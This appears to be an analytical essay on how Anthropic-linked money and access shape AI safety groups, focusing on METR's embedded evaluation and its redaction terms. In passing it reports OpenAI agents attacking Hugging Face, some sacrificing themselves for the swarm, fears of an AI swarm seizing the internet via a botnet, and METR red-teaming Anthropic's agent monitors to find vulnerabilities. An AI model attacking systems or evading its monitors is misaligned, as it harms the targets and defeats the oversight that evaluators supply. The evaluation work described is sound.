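The election spending is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety groups serve an interest the frontier labs share. Brockman and Anthropic financed opposite sides of the same primary. OpenAI was also divided internally. Chris Lehane had helped found Leading the Future, while some OpenAI employees gave money to the committees opposing it.

The evidence better supports a narrower charge, that Anthropic and part of the safety movement are political allies. They share an opponent and some candidates, and one leader, Carson, connects a safety think tank to the company's money. The alliance could benefit Anthropic because members of Congress who want a safety law may turn first to the lab that helped their friends, and Anthropic can offer them a text it has already written.

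Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its share sale that it had contributed to political organisations, and that the rules it supports could raise its costs and slow its growth "relative to competitors". Companies list every risk they can in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is only modest evidence that Anthropic isn't seeking regulation to protect itself from competitors. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, reads the prospectus alongside the company's draft bill and concludes that Anthropic wants regulation as long as it keeps control of it. The draft would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people, which officials could rarely prove in advance.

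The draft federal bill is a better test of the safety groups' dependence on Anthropic than the elections were. Anthropic and the groups agreed on the 2025 moratorium, so no group had to choose between its principles and its donor. But their interests differ on how many state laws to give up in exchange for a federal one. The Future of Life Institute has already criticised the draft. If Public First and Americans for Responsible Innovation accept a weak federal law that Anthropic wants and that groups without its money oppose, the critics' case will be much stronger.

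## Safety funders who own shares in Anthropic

Anthropic's $40 million for Public First went straight from the company to a political group. Critics also describe a less direct dependence, through people who own Anthropic shares and give to AI safety. Their argument forms a chain:

1. Early investors in Anthropic, and more recently its employees, hold shares that gain value when the company does well.
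2. These people give money to safety groups, either directly or through a philanthropy.
3. The groups need the money, so they avoid conclusions that would hurt Anthropic.
4. The laws they recommend and the grades they give the labs therefore favour the company.

There is good evidence that the money flows this way, but much less that it has changed what the groups recommend.

### What the investors own

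In May 2021 Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype, led a group of investors who put $124 million into Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz was one of them. Forbes reported in November 2025 that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had moved their stake, worth an estimated $500 million, into an unnamed nonprofit vehicle early that year. Tuna said they wanted to put any large return back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

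After the transfer, the couple should no longer profit personally if Anthropic does well, but their philanthropy will have more to give away, so the groups that depend on its grants also have an interest in Anthropic's share price. Selling the shares and putting the cash into an index fund would have dealt with both conflicts of interest, although shares in a private company are harder to sell.

In September 2026 a claim circulated that the Anthropic stake of Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, had grown from about $500 million to over $7 billion. No known filing or statement by the couple supports it. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* summarises the foundation's tax returns up to June 2024, before the transfer. The balance sheet in the foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* for the year to June 2023 gives totals for stocks, bonds and other investments, without naming any company.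 It also isn't clear that Good Ventures is the nonprofit that received the shares. The $7 billion figure may have been confused with the foundation's total assets, which were $7.94 billion in June 2024, or with the roughly $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has given away since 2011.

It may also be roughly right. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026, about 24 times as much. A stake worth $500 million at the start of that period could well have passed $7 billion, even after new share issues diluted it. The size of the stake matters for the dependence claim. Forbes put the couple's personal fortune at $11 billion and the foundation's assets at about $10 billion. A $500 million stake is about 2% of that total, too little to sway a funder much, while a $7 billion stake would be a quarter or more of what they have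 to give.

It is unclear how many Anthropic shares Tallinn still owns. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter article, says he also attends the company's board meetings as an observer. He backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has given $150 million since 2019, and is the main funder of SaferAI, the nonprofit that rates the labs' safety frameworks. The article is useful on personal ties, but its totals are unreliable. It gives the same figure, $336 million, for Coefficient's grants to AI safety and for its grants to all causes.

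### OpenAI's grant and Anthropic's president

Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, had close ties to OpenAI before Anthropic existed. When it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. It received no shares for the grant, and Forbes reports that neither the couple nor their foundation has a stake in OpenAI.

Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, who left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic and is now its president. He joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. By then, Alexander Berger had been Coefficient's chief executive for more than a year. The article found no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic had influenced Coefficient's grants.

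The conflict was probably more serious before Karnofsky changed jobs. From 2021 until he stepped back in 2023, he helped lead Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, while married to Anthropic's president, who held a founder's stake in the company. In those years Open Philanthropy paid for some of the research behind the first proposals to license AI and restrict open-weight models. Nobody hid the marriage, so outsiders could know about the conflict, but disclosure did not remove it.

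### How much the groups need the money

The Chronicle of Philanthropy puts Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety at more than $580 million. In a 2024 blog post quoted by the Chronicle, Berger credited the funder's AI grantees with helping to shape policy after ChatGPT appeared, and wrote that without them "policymakers would have been slower to act". The funder therefore agrees with its critics that the money affected policy.

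Several safety groups would struggle without Coefficient's money. The Center for AI Safety got nearly half its operating revenue in 2022 and 2023 from Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy. Redwood Research, the AI safety laboratory that supported SB 53, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. In November 2025, Coefficient gave it $36 million. Nonprofits often record a grant for several years' work in a single year, so the drop in 2024 may mean little. But an organisation that relies on large, irregular grants has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the funder.

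The founder of Coordinal Research, a small safety organisation, wrote in May 2026 that there was "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". He was not neutral, because Coefficient had turned down his request for $1 million, but Coefficient itself has publicly appealed for more funders to enter the field. In a conversation published by Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, Tuna said that Coefficient directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025, though much of that went to causes other than AI safety, such as reducing lead poisoning.

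Berger responded to the charge that Coefficient is close to Anthropic in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he said, adding that Coefficient lacked the personal stakes that others had in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. This fairly describes Berger and his staff, but it is less convincing about the institution, because its main donors put their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit and its next large donors may be Anthropic employees.

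### Donations from lab employees

Some of those employees were giving before the company went public. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and builds tools for overseeing them, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, says that all of this money came as unrestricted donations and that no developer gave directly. Transluce had not done any paid evaluations.

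The policy bars funders from controlling what Transluce publishes. Nobody at Transluce may evaluate a developer in which they or their spouse have a significant financial interest. When Transluce publishes findings about a particular model for public accountability, it must disclose any money from that model's developer, the developer's immediate competitors, or the employees of either.

These rules are better than most critics of the field would expect, but the percentages count only people who worked for a developer when they gave, so money from a former employee or an outside investor would not appear in the 32%. The policy also omits the number of employees who gave. If one person provided the whole 32%, Transluce could lose nearly a third of its income over a single disagreement, whereas each of fifty donors would have little influence.

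Much more of this money is coming. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026) reported that staff could sell 10% of theirs on the first day. All seven founders plan to give away 80% of their equity. *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (Inquisitr, 2026) valued this pledge at the offering price. After a day's trading, the company was worth $1.75 trillion, according to *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026). At that valuation, the pledge would be worth about $131 billion.

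| Estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, mid-2026 | $37.8 billion | The founders' pledge at an earlier valuation |
| Inquisitr, November 2026 | $112 billion | The founders' pledge at the offering price |
| Inquisitr, November 2026 | $156 billion | A new Public Benefit Fund with 5% of Anthropic's shares, staff pledges and company matches |
| Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, May 2026 | $370 billion | New charitable assets from public offerings by both Anthropic and OpenAI |

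The estimates overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. They are mostly paper wealth, and the founders have not said who will receive their money. Donors in these circles often give to global health and animal welfare as well as AI safety. Even so, 1% of the founders' pledge at the offering price would be $1.1 billion, nearly twice what Open Philanthropy had spent on AI safety by the Chronicle's count. Berger told Smith that if donors spent a tenth of Ransohoff's $370 billion each year, that would be like adding four or five more Gates Foundations.

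Anthropic itself has also promised money. In June it pledged $200 million to help workers displaced by AI, starting with research on AI's effects (Fortune, 2026). The company is therefore funding research into harms it may cause.

### Worries within the safety community

In March 2026 a member of the effective altruism movement, which helped build the AI safety field, argued that this money could capture the groups without anyone intending it, because lab employees share colleagues, information and a financial interest in their company. If they mostly fund groups whose work is compatible with the company's plans, those groups will grow and groups that want the company to stop will stay small, even if no donor asks a grantee for a more favorable report.

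This is more plausible than bribery and harder to detect, because every researcher in such a field could be honest. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* adds that Coefficient now helps create organisations where it sees gaps, as well as choosing among existing ones. A group that would have been hard on Anthropic might never be founded, and nobody can measure how much criticism is lost that way.

The argument assumes that lab employees want roughly the same things, which Leicht doubts in *The Flood*. He describes an "astounding" range of views among prospective donors, including people who want to nationalise the labs or keep the most advanced models off the market. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the petition by more than 1,000 AI employees for an option to slow down also suggest that lab employees are not uniformly loyal shareholders.

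Leicht fears that too much money will reach the few safety organisations in Washington with experienced political staff, tie the whole field to their tactics and provoke a backlash. This is almost the opposite of capture by the labs. His example is the reaction to Trahan and Obernolte's June draft on pre-emption. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan, one of which ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht liked the draft and thought the campaign would scare off other legislators. His account is evidence against the idea that the group stays quiet to please the industry, although its president also runs Public First. Leicht wants donors to fund many competing groups, including some that call for a pause. That would make the field less dependent on any one funder, but would not reduce its dependence on Anthropic's share price.

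### What the critics say

The conservative *Washington Examiner* made the accusation nine days after Coxon resigned. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reported that organisations warning of AI's harms "are backed by allies of the technology firm Anthropic". "Allies" is a loose word for people with different ties to the company. Moskovitz invested in it, Karnofsky works there, and an Anthropic employee who gives to Transluce may want her employer watched more closely.

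The Foundation for Freedom Online, a right-leaning group, describes a "reinforcing system" in which companies commission evaluations, safety groups interpret the alarming results, philanthropies subsidise journalists to cover them, and public fear gives the evaluators more power. It also says that investors in the labs support the institutions that assess them, which is true of Tallinn and SaferAI. But the same loop could also work if the warnings were accurate, and some of the alarming incidents, such as the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face in July, happened outside any evaluator's report.

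Both critics have political reasons to dislike the safety groups, but the conflict of interest they point to deserves attention regardless of who raises it. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* makes much the same complaint, although it calls for stronger oversight of the labs. It notes that an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and comments on how the ratings work, and that SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy.

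### What a funder's stake can show

A shareholding shows that a funder would gain from certain conclusions, but not that the funder asked for them or that a group would have concluded anything else without the grant. Moskovitz and Tuna were interested in AI risk before they invested in Anthropic. *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) lists their $1 million gift to the Future of Life Institute, which Forbes dates to about a decade ago, years before Anthropic was founded. They seem to have bought the shares because they were already worried about AI, so the shares are less likely to be the reason for their concern.

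The best evidence that sponsorship can affect research even when researchers are honest comes from medicine. A Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), compared drug and device studies paid for by manufacturers with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. They scored no worse on the usual measures of quality, so readers could not have spotted the difference by checking the methods.

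The effect of funding on results may well be smaller in AI safety than in drug trials. A drug company often designs the trial of its own product, chooses what to compare it with and controls the data. Moskovitz and Tallinn are shareholders in Anthropic rather than the company itself, and a general grant gives them no say in any particular grade an evaluator gives. Nobody has measured the effect in AI safety, and doing so would be hard because there are too few evaluators to compare those that receive Anthropic-linked money with those that don't.

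The early proposals to restrict open-weight models fit the critics' theory best, because some came from groups that Open Philanthropy funded while its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, owned shares in a closed lab. But Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, had the most to lose from the proposals. If he still held many Meta shares, he had financial reasons both to support the restrictions and to oppose them.

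In other cases, the groups have done things that an Anthropic shareholder would be unlikely to fund. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first, but has lowered its score from 2.2 to about 1.7 out of 5. The Center for AI Safety organised November's statement against Anthropic, and the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, wants the company to stop its work on self-improving AI. Some of these groups may have been free to attack Anthropic because they no longer needed its investors' money, which would support the critics' case.

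The public offering makes the conflict of interest larger. If a law to slow AI development cut Anthropic's share price by a tenth, the founders' pledge would lose about $11 billion in value. That figure overstates the pressure on any single group, since each would bear only a small part of the loss. But a field funded mainly by such gifts would put its own income at risk by campaigning for such a law.

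The writer who raised the worry in March also proposed ways to test it over five years. Signs of capture would include money from Anthropic shares growing to more than 40% of nonprofit funding for AI safety, and groups that call for binding limits on the labs growing more slowly than the rest of the field. Slower growth for those groups would be much better evidence that the money was determining which critics survive, since the funding share could rise simply because Anthropic's employees became rich and generous.

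## METR as an outside evaluator inside Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, has fewer financial ties to the labs than many safety groups. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier-lab employees, who supplied 38% of Transluce's revenue in 2025. But it needs a lab's permission to examine the lab's unreleased models or internal records. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees a place in its offices. METR is therefore a good case for studying whether a safety group can come to depend on a lab for access instead of money.

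### Amodei's plan to slow the frontier

The arrangement grew out of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that Dario Amodei published on 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, some of which sacrificed themselves for the group's success. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

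Amodei did not want companies to stop training models. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Today's models, in his view, would let researchers make good use of an extra year or two. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
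2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Amodei named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

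### Whether a joint slowdown would be a cartel

An agreement between the labs to slow down could be illegal, because antitrust law generally stops competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, on the grounds that customers benefit from competition. In June, after Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated and verified pause, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one. Amodei conceded that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The obvious form of support is an antitrust exemption, which would let the labs agree to slow down without fear of prosecution.

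Competitors who agree to hold back with the government's permission look very much like a cartel, the word Andreessen used in 2023 for AI vendors protected by regulation. Trent (2026) wrote in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Amodei's talk of slowing the "frontier" "functions like a moat", and noted that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis all agreed with it within hours. Karpf (2026) accepted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition was driving a dangerous race, but questioned whether the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to go public.

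Amodei's essay offers some support for the critics' view. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". An agreement with that result would tend to preserve the companies' current ranking. It could also save them money, since each could spend less to keep up. Cartels often collapse because their members cheat in secret, and inspectors inside every company would make cheating harder. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise about pacing.

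If the danger is real, though, a slowdown needs inspectors to check compliance, just as an arms-control treaty does. Whether it would protect incumbents depends more on which companies it covers. If only the leading labs slow down, the companies behind them can catch up, which a cartel would not want. If the same limit applies to everyone, a newcomer could catch up with Anthropic but would struggle to overtake it.

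In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Such a law would partly answer the cartel objection because Congress would set the limits instead of the companies, although Congress would be working from an outline by the head of one of those companies.

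None of this legal trouble affects the first step. A single company can invite evaluators in without asking its competitors or the government.

### What METR may see and publish

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's team had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six team members had company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Their access is roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

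METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). Anthropic can require redactions, but says it limits these to narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about its models' design (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

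These terms are much better than the ones METR had accepted before. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto their review and to redact any part of it. Anthropic used neither right, and they said they made only minor changes after its comments and did not change their conclusions. But an unused veto can still affect a review, because the reviewers know about it while they write.

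Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Tests are hard to repeat under this arrangement, since nobody outside Anthropic can rerun an assessment that relies on its private data.

### The contract with Accenture

A month earlier, Anthropic had announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, would lead a team to test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. METR is much smaller, although it is growing. Its *Updates* page records about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August 2026.

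Anthropic pays Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that when Anthropic announced this arrangement, it said pooled or government funding would be better. The company also acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. Companies normally pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors must follow detailed rules and can lose their licences, while no comparable rules exist for AI evaluators.

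Anthropic's own principles make the contract look worse. In its October announcement, it said that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. According to The Decoder, a legal framework Anthropic proposed would also require large developers to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, a standard Accenture could hardly meet. Accenture is big enough to survive losing the contract, so it depends on Anthropic less than a small firm would. But it also earns money by helping other businesses adopt AI, which gives it a commercial interest in people's trust in the technology.

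METR would pass the financial test much more easily. Whether it would pass the operational test is less clear, because its six embedded staff work in Anthropic's building, on Anthropic's equipment, with information from Anthropic's employees.

### The case against METR's independence

Four days after Amodei's essay came out, Gyges (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few people, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. White House officials quoted by Axios have also attacked METR's independence, although the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence relies on companies working with independent auditors or evaluators.

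Gyges considers the personal ties the most serious problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges writes that an accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would normally have to stay off the audit, and that such a history between the accountant's managers and the client's managers would also matter.

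METR's published policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Disclosure lets readers take those conflicts into account, but an evaluator may still hesitate to write something that would get a friend into trouble. METR could rent an office in a different building, but it can do less about the friendships.

The financial objections are weaker. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made by frontier-lab employees or at their direction. It has enough funders that it could lose one and keep operating. Its listed supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the British government's AI Security Institute. It also earns a small part of its income by giving technical help to the European AI Office.

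However, METR accepts large numbers of free tokens, the units in which labs sell the use of their models. Gyges notes that tokens are the labs' main product and that METR's are worth millions of dollars. No evaluator can test a model without using it, and if METR paid full price, its donors' money would become revenue for the labs. But METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering, which is a subsidy. It could buy those tokens now that it has raised $71 million.

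Gyges also traces $10 million that METR received from a RAND programme back to Coefficient Giving, whose main donors invested in Anthropic. Coefficient had also funded the Alignment Research Center, which METR split from in 2023. Several prominent METR employees used to hold prominent jobs at Coefficient, and METR thanked Holden Karnofsky, now at Anthropic, in some of its early work. Gyges suspects there was a tacit understanding that the RAND money would end up at METR, but admits having no proof. METR's funding page does not name RAND or Coefficient, though its list of supporters ends with "many others".

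The same page shows a more direct link. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund for recommending grants to it, and Jaan Tallinn, who backs that fund, led the 2021 investment in Anthropic. METR's ban on donations from lab employees does not apply to the labs' investors, so an early investor can support METR through a fund even though an employee with a few shares cannot donate.

Gyges cites METR's figure of about 35 employees and doubts that more than a tiny fraction work directly on evaluations. That estimate seems too low, since METR lists 27 technical staff and has since placed six people at Anthropic alone. But Anthropic employs thousands, and six people cannot follow everything it does, however good their access. Accenture could send far more people, though it would find it harder than METR to show that they were independent.

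The last objection is that METR's access depends on Anthropic's goodwill. Bank supervisors work for the government, which can punish a bank, and the bank cannot ask them to leave. METR's people know that Anthropic can send them home if they become too troublesome. Gyges thinks Anthropic should at least have signed a legal agreement that gave an auditor enforceable powers of oversight. METR's right to publish without a veto gives it some protection, because it could tell the public if Anthropic threw it out, but does not give it any right to stay.

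Gyges goes too far in calling Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors a "malicious lie" and in calling METR complicit because it did not correct Amodei. Amodei cited banking as a precedent for putting outsiders inside a company, and METR staff had earlier tried to dispel the belief that they had official oversight of the labs. But the comparison was misleading, because bank supervision depends on the supervisor's legal power.

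### A standard for independence and its gaps

In November the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter on embedded evaluators, saying that frontier companies should rely on evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who also studies industry ties in academic science, examined the members' own funding and staff in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). Bak-Coleman described a recurring pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities help to create evaluators, and staff move between all three. For example, a METR board member and former chief operating officer had been a founding adviser to Transluce. The head of another member, Guidelight, had worked at OpenAI, at CSET and at a philanthropy that funds AI safety.

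Bak-Coleman asks how the public would react if the companies were BP and Shell, and a charity built on oil money paid for the inspectors. This is a good test of how the arrangement looks. METR's conflict policy includes a similar test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". But Bak-Coleman's map of connections does not show that any evaluator softened a finding. The field is also young, and many people who know enough to evaluate a frontier model learned how at a frontier lab. Excluding all of them would make evaluators more independent but less competent.

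After people involved in the Forum pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, its 19-page independence standard, he wrote a second article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). In it, he complains that the standard ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest, and lists five gaps.

| Subject | What AEF-1 covers | What it misses, according to Bak-Coleman |
|---|---|---|
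| Jobs | Evaluators who work for the company or a direct competitor at the time | Recent jobs, past consulting and job offers under discussion |
| Competitors | Disclosure of a competitor's shares in the evaluator | An express ban on control by a competitor |
| Personal ties | Shares held by a spouse or dependant | Many ties to other relatives, friends and colleagues |
| Future access | No effective safeguard | The hope that a favourable report will bring another invitation |
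| Donors | No requirement to disclose donors' stakes in AI companies | Funders who profit if the company does well |

His examples about jobs involve METR. It published an assessment of Anthropic two weeks before the company's shares began trading, and one person who worked on the assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic. The AEF-1 checklist recorded no conflict under simultaneous employment because the person did not yet work there. Another METR employee, Tom Cunningham, had recently left OpenAI when he contributed to a report that covered OpenAI, and that report's checklist did not mention his old job. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

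The job talks are the most serious problem in either article. METR disclosed them itself, so AEF-1's general rule on disclosing conflicts brought to light a conflict that the checklist did not. But disclosure was not enough, because an evaluator who may soon receive a salary and shares from a company has an obvious reason not to upset it. METR should have taken that person off the assessment, as an accounting firm normally would.

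Bak-Coleman points to Goodfire, which OpenAI chose as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before, though he acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether it has any control over the company. The worry here is that a lab might gain influence over the inspection of a competitor, rather than over its own inspector.

Better rules could close most of these gaps. For instance, a standard could ban job talks during an evaluation and for a year afterwards, or require donors to disclose their shares. Future access is harder to address with rules, because an evaluator will want to return as long as the company decides whom to invite.

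### How METR has judged Anthropic

METR's published reviews show more independence than its critics expected, but not enough to settle the matter. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about catastrophic risk from models that automate AI research. Anthropic was expected to revise the report, so METR published its original review, an updated review that anticipated the revisions, and an account of what had changed between the two after the company responded.

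The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues was harsher. It called Anthropic's next report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR's best guess was still that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low in July, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

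Anthropic could have vetoed this review but did not. A safety group that existed to flatter Anthropic would have been unlikely to publish such a verdict when the company was about to sell shares to the public.

METR followed a similar pattern in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement is substantive because companies use such thresholds to decide when to take more care.

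A sceptic could say that METR criticises Anthropic's reasoning but keeps agreeing with its conclusions, as a dependent evaluator would. Stern language would make such an evaluator look independent while leaving the company free to carry on. But an honest evaluator would write the same reviews if the risks were low and Anthropic had argued for this badly, so the reviews so far don't show whether METR is independent. A review in which METR publicly said that Anthropic should not have released a model would be much stronger evidence of independence.

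Access to the companies' systems has also let METR find faults that outsiders could not have. In March it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported that a METR employee and one from Redwood Research had done the same at OpenAI. These findings embarrassed the companies a little but also helped them fix the faults, so they are weaker evidence of METR's independence than the disputes over risk.

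### What readers cannot see

The November work also included METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

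Anthropic has a good reason for some of this secrecy. A detailed account of how it uses AI to speed up research might help its competitors do the same, which Amodei says he wants to prevent. Publishing one would also reduce Anthropic's lead, so it is often impossible to tell a safety reason for a redaction from a commercial one.

The redaction rights were also broader than those in the October announcement, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, not just information in a few narrow categories. The assessment may have run on different terms from those planned for the embedded team, but it shows how much depends on the wording of each agreement. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts, who cannot check that evidence, might have read it differently.

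In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR acknowledged that it had held back some unflattering claims to preserve its working relationships with the companies. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, since nobody outside would have known, but the admission is the best evidence of its dependence. It confirms the critics' suspicion that the need for access has affected what METR publishes.

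Money does not explain this, since METR was not taking fees from any of the four companies and no donor had to ask for anything. A group that loses a donor can look for another, as METR did when it reduced its reliance on Coefficient, but nobody else can provide access to Anthropic. METR's refusal of lab money, which is stricter than the policy of many safety groups, therefore protects it from financial pressure but not from the threat of losing access. Working with several labs helps somewhat, because METR would still have work if one of them shut it out, but each lab can see how METR treats the others.

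The October terms address only part of the problem. They stop Anthropic from blocking a report and let METR tell the public when the company has removed something. They don't cover claims that METR itself decides not to write down, because Anthropic has then redacted nothing. METR could reduce this problem by stating in every report how many claims it left out to protect a relationship, and how serious they were.

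Taking the choice of evaluator away from the company would be a more lasting solution. Anthropic's proposed framework includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that developers cannot choose the most lenient one, and Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators. If a public body chose the evaluator and the company had to let it in, METR would have much less reason to hold back an unflattering claim. But METR's staff would still have friends at Anthropic, and some might still want to work there.
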